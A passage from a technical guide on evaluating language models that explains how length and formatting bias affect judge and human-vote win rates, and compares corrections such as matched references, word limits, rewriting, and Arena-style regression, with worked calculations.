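| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The wide ranges cause problems near their boundaries. An answer of 195 words is compared with a reference that averages 146 words, while one of 205 words is compared with a reference that averages 355. Ten extra words can therefore turn an advantage in length into a large disadvantage. Within a range, there is no correction for length, since answers of 210 and 390 words are compared with the same reference.

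A team comparing only two versions doesn't need references. It can sample several answers from each version and judge the pair closest in length, one from each. However, this will often match an unusually short answer from the wordier version with an unusually long one from the other.

### Desirability and information mass

AdapAlpaca is based on a theory of why longer answers win. Hu and colleagues treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It covers correctness, consistency, tone and similar qualities, and by definition it doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures the information in the answer that the instruction doesn't already determine.

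To test the first part, they told GPT-4 to be biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or verbose ("verbose" meant full of broad, unrelated details), and kept the entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. All five kinds of answer lost to the ordinary ones more often than they won. Instructions to be relevant or logical raised the win rate above 50%. They also repeated an ordinary answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50% too.

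To test the second part, they asked for concise or detailed answers. Concise answers won 16% of comparisons with ordinary answers, and detailed answers won 66%. The detailed answers also had higher entropy than the concise ones.

The result for the pasted answers matches Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 does not usually reward repetition. The rest of the evidence is weaker. A model asked to be brief can leave out a necessary step as well as detail, and nobody measured desirability separately. The theory is also hard to refute, because any result that information mass doesn't explain can be attributed to desirability. For instance, the longest references have the highest entropy but win less often than those of 600 to 800 words, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability. If the theory is right, matching answers on length also removes some credit for telling the reader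 more, which the tester may or may not want.

### How matched scores compare with human votes

Twenty-five people who work with language models voted on both kinds of comparison, with five for each part of the data. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for rich detail, relevance and logic.

| Answers | Judge, original baseline | The same, length-controlled | People, original baseline | Judge, matched | People, matched |
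|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4, enhanced | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 11.1% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 50.8% | 38.6% | 46.1% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 56.5% | 42.6% | 53.5% | 50.9% | 51.6% |

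On answers matched for length, the judge's win rates were within about one point of people's. Hu and colleagues also compared the length-controlled win rate with people's votes against the original baseline. They found gaps of up to 24 points and concluded that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. But length control estimates the result at equal length, so it should differ from votes on answers of unequal length.

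People's votes on matched answers are a fairer standard. Measured against them, the regression is off by 6, 2 and 10 points for GPT-4, but still by 18 points for Llama's concise answers and 22 for those of a third model, Qwen1.5 72B. Regression does seem to overrate these very short answers, though matching may underrate them, because a 40-word answer is still compared with a reference that averages 146 words.

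The researchers also used AdapAlpaca to evaluate Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. Responses averaged about 80 words longer after DPO at each model size.

| Size | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Win rate on AdapAlpaca | Share of gain left, in points | Share left, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 79% | 56% |
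| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 84% | 67% |

Log-odds are again the better scale, but even these shares may be too high, since many answers could be 80 words longer and still fall in the same length range.

### Giving both models the same word limit

A tester can also ask for answers of similar length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) adds a sentence before each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, telling the model to use at most a given number of words. The limit for each prompt is the length of the shortest of three ordinary answers, from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that shortest answer is also the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, the judge compares it with the baseline, using the original prompt without the length limit.

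The last column below divides each win rate by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate when within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

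Llama 3 70B comes first overall because it usually kept to the limit. Among answers within the limit, it trails GPT-4o by 16 points. Each model complied on different prompts, so the last column is not a fair ranking either, but testers should still report compliance and quality separately.

Newer models are better at staying under a word limit than at writing to an exact length. In *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 19 of 26 models scored above 90 out of 100 when told to write at most a certain number of words, but most scored below 60 when told to write exactly that number. The scores measure how closely answers followed the length instruction, not the share that complied. The limits also ran as high as 8,192 words, which few answers would exceed even without a limit.

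In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested very short answers. Asked for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, complied 49.5% of the time. Six of the other nine models stayed within a range of 8 to 12 words 89.4% of the time. Neither benchmark measures how often a 2026 flagship exceeds a 200-word limit, so a team would need to count violations in the two versions it is comparing.

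Compliance with a length instruction also depends on its wording. When Zhan and colleagues replaced "Answer using exactly N words" with "Use no word count except N", compliance fell from 49.2% to 18.7%. Among pairs of models whose compliance differed under both wordings, 24.1% changed order. A team should therefore try at least two phrasings before it attributes a difference in compliance to the models.

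A maximum also allows answers to differ in length. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 187 words and Llama 3 8B averaged 145. Asking for a range, such as 150 to 200 words, brings answers closer in length. Seven vision-language models in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) kept 80.1% of their critiques within a range of 50 to 150 words, and every miss was too long. Enforcing length with a token cap is risky, because in the same experiment a 200-token cap cut off 92.1% of one model's critiques mid-sentence. For exact control, the method in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) prompts the model to print a countdown marker for every word.

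### What a word limit hides

Comparisons under a word limit don't test the answers that users normally get, so their results can be misleading. Yuan and colleagues trained one 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with ordinary DPO and another with their own method, DPO on examples that included word limits. On prompts with a limit, the first model won 4.6% of comparisons and the second won 13.6%. On ordinary prompts, the first won 8.6% and the second won 9.9%.

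Most of the nine-point gain under limits came from the second model keeping to the limit more often. The first model broke it 65.8% of the time and the second 7.1%. Among answers within the limit, their win rates were about 13% and 15%, so the headline scores alone greatly overstate how much the answers improved.

A length limit can also hide a model's tendency to write too much by default. *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark of mental health support, tried a judge prompt that lowered a model's ratings if more than 10% of its turns ran past four sentences. All scores fell, but they returned to roughly their usual level once the models were told to keep to four sentences. The models could write short turns but often didn't without the instruction, and users seldom specify a length.

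The choice of word limit also affects the result. One of Yuan and colleagues' Llama 3 models had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate between 23% and 29%, depending on the word limits in its prompts. Testing at two or three limits shows whether one version leads at all of them or only at the shorter ones.

### Stripping markdown or rewriting both answers

With rewriting, both models answer normally and the tester changes the answers afterwards. The simplest change is to strip the markdown symbols with a short program and have the judge compare the plain versions. This leaves the words unchanged and requires little beyond the new judgments.

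Stripping the formatting from an answer can damage it. A table becomes a string of words, nested steps lose their order, and deleting asterisks may remove multiplication signs. The program that strips the formatting should leave code and formulas alone, and the tester should set aside prompts that ask for a table or list. Even then, text written as bullet points reads like fragments without the bullets, which penalises the answer that used them. Stripping also doesn't remove differences in length and tone.

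A third model can remove more of the difference by rewriting both answers in one house style, such as plain paragraphs of about 150 words in a neutral tone. If a new version wins 60% of the original comparisons and 54% after rewriting, the six-point drop is an estimate of how much presentation contributed. The tester must rewrite both answers, even if one is already close to the house style, because otherwise only the other would benefit from any improvements the rewriter makes.

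### Rewriting twice

Rewriters also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore measures the effect of the requested change plus the effect of the corrections. To avoid this, they rewrite each answer a second time, back to its original style, and compare the two rewrites. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same idea in their tests of length and lists.

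For an answer that starts out long, with R as the reward model's score, the calculation is:

effect of length = R(shortened, then lengthened) − R(shortened)

For one that starts out short, it is:

effect of length = R(lengthened) − R(lengthened, then shortened)

The average over all answers is the estimate. If the rewriter corrects typos each time, both terms contain the correction and it cancels.

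Reber and colleagues tested single and double rewrites on film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the first letter affected a reward model's score. The effect should be close to zero. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. As the researchers added more typos, the naive estimate (the average score with the feature minus the average without it) and the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

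On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. One reward model, trained to be less biased towards length, had improved less than the naive method suggested.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer dataset with their scores, which all lie between 0.08 and 0.17. Averaged over the eight, the estimated advantage of a longer answer is 0.014 by the naive method, 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are too few for a real estimate, but they show that the rewriter changes style as well as length, which explains the gap between one rewrite and two. For example, the rewriter turned an uncapitalised fragment about early shooter games into tidy prose when lengthening it, and kept the prose tidy when shortening it again.

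Reber and colleagues probably go too far in suggesting that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their proof assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. This is plausible for typos but less so for length, because a rewriter that expands an answer tends to add facts, while one that shortens it has to leave things out. In one example, the rewriter lengthened a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives and then shortened it, but the result still contained added explanation. If the "short" version keeps such additions, the two rewrites differ less than a naturally long and a naturally short answer would, and RATE understates the effect of length.

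RATE also estimates only how a judge responds to one style feature, whereas a team usually wants to know which of two versions gives better answers.

### Checking what the rewriter changed

Rewriting answers can remove real differences in quality between them. Suppose the old version of a model warns that a command deletes unsaved work, and the new version doesn't. The rewriter may drop the warning to make the paragraph tidier. It may also correct a wrong date in the new version's answer. Rewriting the edited answers again would not restore the warning or the error.

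Such changes can be drastic. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the original answer asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The rewriter, told only to make the tone positive, replaced the question with an explanation of the service Task Rabbit. Four checks can catch most problems of this kind:

1. Plant caveats and factual errors in some answers and count how many survive. If all 60 planted caveats do, the true loss rate is probably below 5%.

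2. Mark answers to questions with known solutions before and after rewriting. Each version should get as many right as before.

3. Have a program compare the numbers, names, links and negations in each original and its rewrite. A person should read every flagged pair and a random sample of the others.

4. Rewrite answers that are already in the house style and have the judge compare them with the originals. A win rate above 50% for the rewrites measures the rewriter's polish. Do this separately for each version, because sloppy answers gain more from polishing than clean ones.

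If a rewrite fails, the tester should redo it rather than drop the pair, because failures may be more common with one version's answers and dropping those pairs could bias the result. Rewriting is cheap enough to repeat. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o.

### Choosing a design

The table gives the new work per prompt for a comparison of two versions, except in the last row.

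| Design | Held fixed | Must assume | New work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Style differences, in the formula only | The formula describes the effect of style correctly | None, if the votes exist |
| Matched references | Range of lengths | The references are equally good at every length | Two judgments |
| Same word limit | Maximum length | Answers under a limit reflect ordinary quality | Two answers, one judgment |
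| Stripped markdown | Formatting | The text still reads properly | One judgment |
| Both answers rewritten | Whatever the house style specifies | The rewriter keeps the substance and helps both versions equally | Two rewrites, one judgment |
| RATE | Everything except one style feature | Side effects are equal in both directions and add to the score | Two rewrites and two scores, or one judgment, per answer |

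Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. To measure the effect of stripping formatting or rewriting answers, the tester also needs verdicts on the original pairs. Using the same prompts for the original and altered pairs gives a more precise estimate of the change in win rate. With 800 prompts and a fifth of the verdicts reversed, the margin of error on that change is about three percentage points, compared with about five for two separate sets of 800. Some verdicts would change even if the answers didn't, so the tester should also judge a sample of unaltered pairs twice.

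## Deciding what a corrected score means

A gap in a style-controlled ranking is a prediction about votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its ratings the way Arena does, a lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes when the two answers do not differ in style. "Style" covers only the features in the regression. The corrected score measures substance, as people often assume, only if quality does not vary with those features.

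### How a correction can erase a real gain

Suppose a team compares a new version of a model with the old one. On half the prompts, the new version adds worked steps, which make its answers longer, and it wins 70% of the votes. On the other half, the answers are equally long and it wins 50%. The raw win rate is 60%.

Let the length difference be 1 where the new version's answers are longer and 0 elsewhere. The regression then has to satisfy two equations:

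equal lengths: model gap = ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

longer answers: model gap + length coefficient = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847

The model gap is exactly zero, the length coefficient is 0.847, and the corrected win rate is 50%. The correction is right if the steps were padding, but it has erased a real gain if they turned wrong answers into right ones. The votes are the same in both cases, so the team has to mark the answers for correctness or compare rewritten versions to find out which is true.

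Each model has one strength parameter for all prompts, which absorbs any constant advantage over its rivals. The length coefficient therefore measures how much better a model does against the same opponent on prompts where its answer is relatively longer. If its answers are also more correct on those prompts, the coefficient includes the effect of correctness.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government, leaving out ties. One standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning (wins divided by losses) when the regression left out model strengths, and 11.0% higher odds when it included them. For average sentence length, the increase in odds fell from 23.7% to 2.3%. Much of the apparent effect of style therefore came from differences between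 models, which the model strengths account for. The strengths can't remove a link between style and quality within one model's answers, which is the problem in the worked-steps example.

On a public leaderboard, all models usually share one length coefficient, so the credit the new version gets for useful steps depends partly on other models' padding. If the shared coefficient were 0.4, the new version's corrected win rate would be about 55%. That is too low if the steps made its answers correct and too high if they were padding.

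When LMSYS listed the limits of its observational analysis, it included a similar case, in which a chain of reasoning makes a response both longer and better. It also wrote that the definition of a confounder (a property that sways the vote without being the quality one wants to measure) is "to some extent up to our interpretation". LMArena applied the same caveat to tone in 2025.

Dubois and colleagues describe length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that the model affects the vote partly through length, and they want to remove that effect. The corrected score measures the direct effect of quality only if nothing unmeasured affects both length and the vote. Worked steps can affect both, because they lengthen the answer and win votes for being correct.

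### Why more votes don't settle it

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined a harder case, in which every answer has its own quality θ and its own fixed style value x:

log-odds(a wins) = (θ_a − θ_b) + c · (x_a − x_b)

Here c is the judge's bias. If we add δ · x to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c, every predicted vote stays the same, so the votes fit any value of c equally well. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from model judges, where even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c. Their software returned a single value only because they had started it from the assumption that quality and style are unrelated.

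Arena's regression has a unique length coefficient because it estimates one strength per model instead of one per answer. But it assumes that, apart from the effects of style, a model's advantage over an opponent is the same on every prompt. That assumption fails if a new version of a model improves only on the prompts where it writes longer answers.

Xu and colleagues solved the problem by having judges compare terse and wordy versions of the same content, and by fixing both versions at the same quality in the regression. The verdicts then determined c, and larger sets determined it more precisely.

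In their simulations, correction helped when quality and style were weakly correlated and hurt once the correlation passed a threshold. That threshold was about 0.45 in their main setting and ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across settings. Real data followed the same pattern. The scores below show agreement with the correct verdict for LLMBar and the share of the best answers recovered for the other two datasets.

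| Data | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, "Neighbor" pairs with an attractive wrong answer | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, "Manual" pairs with an attractive wrong answer | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval (summaries scored by people) | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar (chat answers ranked by GPT-4) | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The LLMBar gains come from a correction fitted with the correct verdicts, so they don't show that votes alone would have been enough. The Nectar loss is also doubtful evidence of harm, because the reference ranking comes from GPT-4, which rewards detail, and a correction that removed a real bias would look harmful against that ranking.

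A team can use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only if the corrected ranking agreed with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With ten or more labels, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of this error could be as high as 6%. The rule also rejected many useful corrections, accepting only 34% of them with ten labels and 59% with forty.

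### Missing, overlapping and uneven features

A corrected score still includes the effect of any style feature that the regression leaves out, such as tone in Arena's first version. Arena's standard features also leave out vocabulary variety. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that each standard deviation increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for bold text.

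Each feature added to the correction can remove more of the effect of presentation from the score, but it can also remove more of the quality. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, controls for whether an answer contains citations. A citation can be decorative, but it can also let a doctor check a dose. Varied vocabulary may likewise come from using precise technical terms.

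Some models' ranks depend heavily on which features the regression controls for. On Compar:IA, controlling for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped 48 places, while GPT-5.3 climbed 43. Adding length and language to the formatting controls raised the share of votes that the regression classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%, so the votes provide little basis for preferring one of these rankings.

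Style features also tend to appear together. On Compar:IA, headings were associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning when fitted alone, but only 9.1% higher odds when the regression included the other formatting features. For lists, the increase fell from 16.8% to 6.6%. Arena's list coefficient also shrank when LMSYS added length to the regression. For an ordinary answer, in which length and formatting rise together, the total correction can be fairly stable even if its division among the features is not. But the correction for a less typical model version, such as one that adds bold text without adding length, depends on the individual coefficients, which are unreliable.

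Finally, the correction applies one coefficient to all tasks, even though style affects them differently. The table shows how the odds of winning on Compar:IA change with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Task | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | +19.0% | +0.8% |
| Coding | +28.1% | +13.1% |
| Writing | +15.1% | −6.1% |
| Advice | +38.9% | −1.5% |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2% |

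Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts by keyword and did not validate the categories, and their estimate for bold text in translation is compatible with no effect. Still, the overall estimate of almost zero for code blocks probably averages out a benefit in coding and a disadvantage in writing. In their formatting-only analysis, bold text also mattered much less in conversations of several turns (+7.4%) than after a single question (+30.1%), although users decide whether to continue a conversation.

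Length had a much larger effect among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%). These estimates use the plain difference in tokens, while Arena's formula uses the relative difference, which should reduce this gap.

### Coefficients that change without any bias

Adding length to a logistic regression can change the estimated gap between two models even when neither writes longer answers on average. Suppose a new version of a model would beat the old one in 62% of comparisons at equal length, a log-odds of 0.5. Its answer is longer in half the comparisons and shorter in the other half, and the judge's length bias adds 2 to its log-odds when its answer is longer and subtracts 2 when it is shorter. The new version then wins 92% of the first half and 18% of the second, so its raw win rate is 55%, a log-odds of 0.21.

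Controlling for length raises the log-odds gap from 0.21 to 0.5, although length gave neither version an overall advantage. Both numbers are correct, since the new version wins 55% of the actual comparisons and would win 62% at equal length. This effect, called non-collapsibility, occurs because the logistic curve flattens towards 0% and 100%, so averaging win probabilities isn't equivalent to averaging log-odds.

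Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out the size of the shift for judges that favour the first answer shown. When a match is nearly even, leaving position out of the regression multiplies the estimated effect of quality by about 1 − D², where D is the judge's rate of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus its rate of choosing the second. For a judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimated effect is about 36% of the true effect, even if every pair appears in both orders. Across 15 real judges, the observed shrinkage closely matched the formula.

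For human votes on Arena, the shift is tiny. At the 2024 length coefficient of 0.249, a length difference of one standard deviation in either direction would shrink the gap between two models by about 1.5%. The shift can be large with a strongly biased model judge, so some of the difference between a raw and a corrected log-odds may not be bias.

### Checking a correction against votes and accuracy tests

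Developers commonly validate a correction by how well its results agree with Arena. This is partly reasonable for length-controlled AlpacaEval, because Dubois and colleagues wanted a cheap substitute for human votes. But they call Arena only a "silver standard" and note that internet users may focus on surface features. If the judge and the voters share a bias, a correction can agree perfectly with Arena and still leave that bias in place. For a correction to Arena's own votes, the test would be circular, because the uncorrected ranking would always agree best with the raw votes.

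High agreement with Arena doesn't imply high agreement with accuracy tests either. *Auto-Arena* (2024) compared rankings of nine models, too few for precise figures, and found a rank correlation with Arena of 0.82 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.56 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 0.37 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Developers can also train for Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They conclude that models overfit to Arena, though the team was led by Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Practice on real users' questions could also make a model better at answering them, so the result doesn't prove the gain was superficial. But Arena-Hard draws on the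 same kind of prompts as Arena, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence of quality.

Accuracy benchmarks offer a better check because their scores don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated how well three versions of the Compar:IA ranking matched seven such measures. The first, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks.

| Measure | Models | Raw | Formatting controlled | Formatting, length and language controlled |
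|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

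Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, and the full correction lowered it on six. None of the differences is statistically clear, and the seven results aren't independent, because they involve many of the same models. Still, the results make a large increase in correlation unlikely. On the Epoch index, the 95% interval for the change in correlation after controlling for formatting runs from −0.079 to +0.054. The seven measures mostly test hard science, mathematics and code, so a correction could still improve the measurement of everyday answers without raising these correlations.

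The same formatting correction slightly increased agreement with all four Arena rankings that the researchers tried. The correlation with Arena's style-controlled French ranking, for example, rose from 0.701 to 0.773. These differences are also uncertain, but validating the correction only against Arena would have suggested an improvement that the accuracy benchmarks did not show.

A plausible new order is also weak evidence that a correction is sound. In July 2026, switching on style control on Compar:IA's live site moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, which many people would find more plausible. It also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th and left it below Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores almost 15 points lower on the Epoch index.

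There is little recent evidence for Arena. *LivingArena* (2026) lists Arena scores from June 10, 2026 beside results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came in that order on Arena and in the reverse order on MMLU-Pro. The Arena scores are presumably style-controlled, since style control became the default in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. But the three models were within 24 points of each other on Arena and within two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and without their raw Arena scores the comparison can't show whether style control helped.

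### Whether style should count

Some argue that raw votes are the right target because style is part of the answer. LMSYS itself wrote that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, which found that cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they learned. The participants were studying, not choosing between chatbots, but the result suggests that some formatting is more than decoration.

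Others want to remove the effect of style from the score because style is easy to imitate. An instruction in the prompt can make a model's answers longer, and a few hundred training pairs can teach a reward model to prefer bold text. Dubois and colleagues say that length may predict quality when a benchmark is new but stop predicting it once developers optimise for the score. AlpacaEval originally had no length correction because people in its data had a preference for longer answers similar to the judge's. Its creators changed their minds after models exploited the judge's bias in ways that human voters would probably have resisted.

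The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious of Arena because of its raw rankings. A Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked far above the rest, while Claude 3.5, one of the best models he had used, ranked much lower. This is one person's experience, and style may not explain the mismatch.

The argument for correcting for style because it is easy to change is convincing when a team can set the style itself. If a system prompt can make every candidate model's responses the same length and layout, a model's default style is no reason to choose it. The argument is weaker when users will see the default responses, because they will then see the style differences that the corrected score leaves out.

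| Decision | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Release a new version with its default style | Raw win rate among the product's own users, plus a check for errors |
| Choose a model whose length and format the team will set | Style-controlled score to make a shortlist, then votes on answers in the chosen style |
| Choose a model whose output only a program will read | Accuracy on the task |
| Judge whether a training method made a model more capable | Accuracy tests, with the style-controlled score as supporting evidence |
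| Publish a general ranking | Both scores, with the style features chosen in advance |

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend the last of these practices for public leaderboards. A large gap between a model's two ranks means that its position depends heavily on presentation, so readers should look at its answers before relying on either rank.

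## Estimating how much of a new version's gain is style

A team can use regression or rewriting to estimate how much of a new version's lead over the old one comes from presentation. The two methods go wrong for different reasons, since a regression can count the effect of useful content as style and a rewriter can change the content. It is therefore worth using both and reporting the range between the two estimates.

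### The procedure

1. Fix everything except the version. Both versions should answer the same prompts, ideally a random sample of the product's own traffic, with the same system prompt, verbosity setting and reasoning effort. Effort is easy to overlook. Claude Opus 5 has five levels and uses "high" by default, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives it 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at the maximum. If the old version ran at high effort and the new one at the maximum, a gain of that size could come entirely from the setting.

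2. Measure the style differences before anyone votes. For each pair of answers, count the visible tokens, headings, bold elements and list items, calculate the relative differences and average them over the prompts. Write down which features will count as style. A team that chooses them after seeing the votes can often find a set that gives the answer it hoped for.

3. Collect the votes with the sides randomised, and mix in some pairs in which both answers come from the same version. Neither answer in such a pair has a stronger model behind it, so these votes help to separate the effect of length from the difference between the versions.

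4. Fit the regression without the style features and then with them. With only two versions, the first fit simply gives the log-odds of the raw win rate. The amount by which the gap changes in the second fit is the estimated effect of style. To get a confidence interval, resample the prompts many times and refit both regressions each time.

5. Rewrite both answers to each prompt in one house style, check that the rewriter kept the content, and collect votes on the rewritten pairs.

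6. Check correctness wherever an answer key or a program can decide it. This step guards against mistaking a real gain for style.

7. Report three win rates with their intervals: raw, at equal style, and on rewritten answers. Give the share due to style as a range.

### A new version that wins 60% of votes

Suppose the new version wins 60 votes for every 40 it loses, and its answers average 600 tokens while the old version's average 400. The calculation below uses the length coefficient of 0.249 that LMSYS published in 2024 and an assumed standard deviation of 0.3 for the length feature.

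length feature = (600 − 400) / (600 + 400) = 0.2

in standard deviations = 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.667

effect of length = 0.249 × 0.667 = 0.166

raw gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

share due to length = 0.166 / 0.405 = 41%

win rate at equal length = σ(0.405 − 0.166) = 56%

With real data, the team should calculate the length feature for each pair of answers and then average the results. The calculation here uses the average lengths as a shortcut, which can give a wrong result if a few very long answers raise one version's average.

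Length may influence voters on another site, or a model judge, more or less than it influenced Arena's voters in 2024. The estimated share of the gain due to style is roughly proportional to the coefficient, so a coefficient twice as large as it should be roughly doubles that share.

| Length coefficient | Share due to length | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16% | 58.4% |
| 0.15 | 25% | 57.6% |
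| 0.249 | 41% | 56.0% |
| 0.35 | 58% | 54.3% |
| 0.50 | 82% | 51.8% |

With a coefficient of 0.61, length would account for the whole lead. The estimate is just as sensitive to the assumed standard deviation. With the coefficient at 0.249, a standard deviation of 0.2 raises length's share of the lead to 61%, and one of 0.4 lowers it to 31%.

### Sampling error

With 1,000 independent votes, the margin of error on a 60% win rate is about three points either way, so the raw gap could be from 0.28 to 0.53 in log-odds. Even if the 0.166 for length were exactly right, length would account for between 31% and 60% of the gap, and the win rate at equal length would be between 53% and 59%.

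Estimating the coefficient from the same 1,000 votes adds more uncertainty. If the relative length of the two answers varies across prompts with the assumed standard deviation of 0.3, the interval for the share is roughly 17% to 65%. Relative length may vary less between two versions of one model, because the new version's answer may be longer on nearly every prompt. With half the variation, the interval widens to about 0% to 84%, which is almost uninformative. The same-version pairs in step 3 are most useful in this case, because their lengths differ in both directions.

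The share of the lead explained by length also becomes meaningless when the lead is small, and the corrected win rate is easier to interpret. If the new version won only 52% of the votes and its answers were longer by the same amount, length would explain about twice the lead. The corrected win rate would be 48%, meaning that the new version would be expected to lose if the answers were equally long.

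### When rewriting gives a different share

Suppose the new version wins 54% of the rewritten comparisons. That is a log-odds of 0.160, so rewriting removed 0.245 of the original 0.405, or 60%. The regression estimate of style's share was lower, at 41%, but the regression included only length, while the rewriter also evened out formatting and tone. The team could add those features to the regression to see whether the two estimates get closer.

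The win rate may also move towards 50% because rewritten answers look alike and raters who find them hard to tell apart vote more carelessly. This would make style look more important than it was. To check for this, the team can rewrite some pairs in which one answer is known to be better and see whether raters still pick it as often as before.

Rewriting can also remove less of the gap than the regression does. If the new version still won 58% of comparisons after rewriting, only 20% of the gap would have disappeared. The extra length may have contained something useful that survived the rewrite, in which case the regression removed too much. Or the rewriter may have improved the new version's answers more than the old version's. Reading a few dozen rewritten pairs should help decide between these explanations.

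Checking correctness can narrow the range further. Suppose 200 of the prompts have known answers. Both versions are right on 130 and wrong on 34, only the new version is right on 24, and only the old one is right on 12. The new version's accuracy is then 77%, and the old one's is 71%. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 would occur about 7% of the time, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence of a real gain.

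Another check is to look separately at the votes on the 164 prompts where both versions were right or both were wrong. If the new version wins 60% there too, voters were rewarding something other than its better accuracy, perhaps a clearer explanation or only a longer one. If its lead nearly vanishes on those prompts and is large on the other 36, the case for a real improvement is much stronger.

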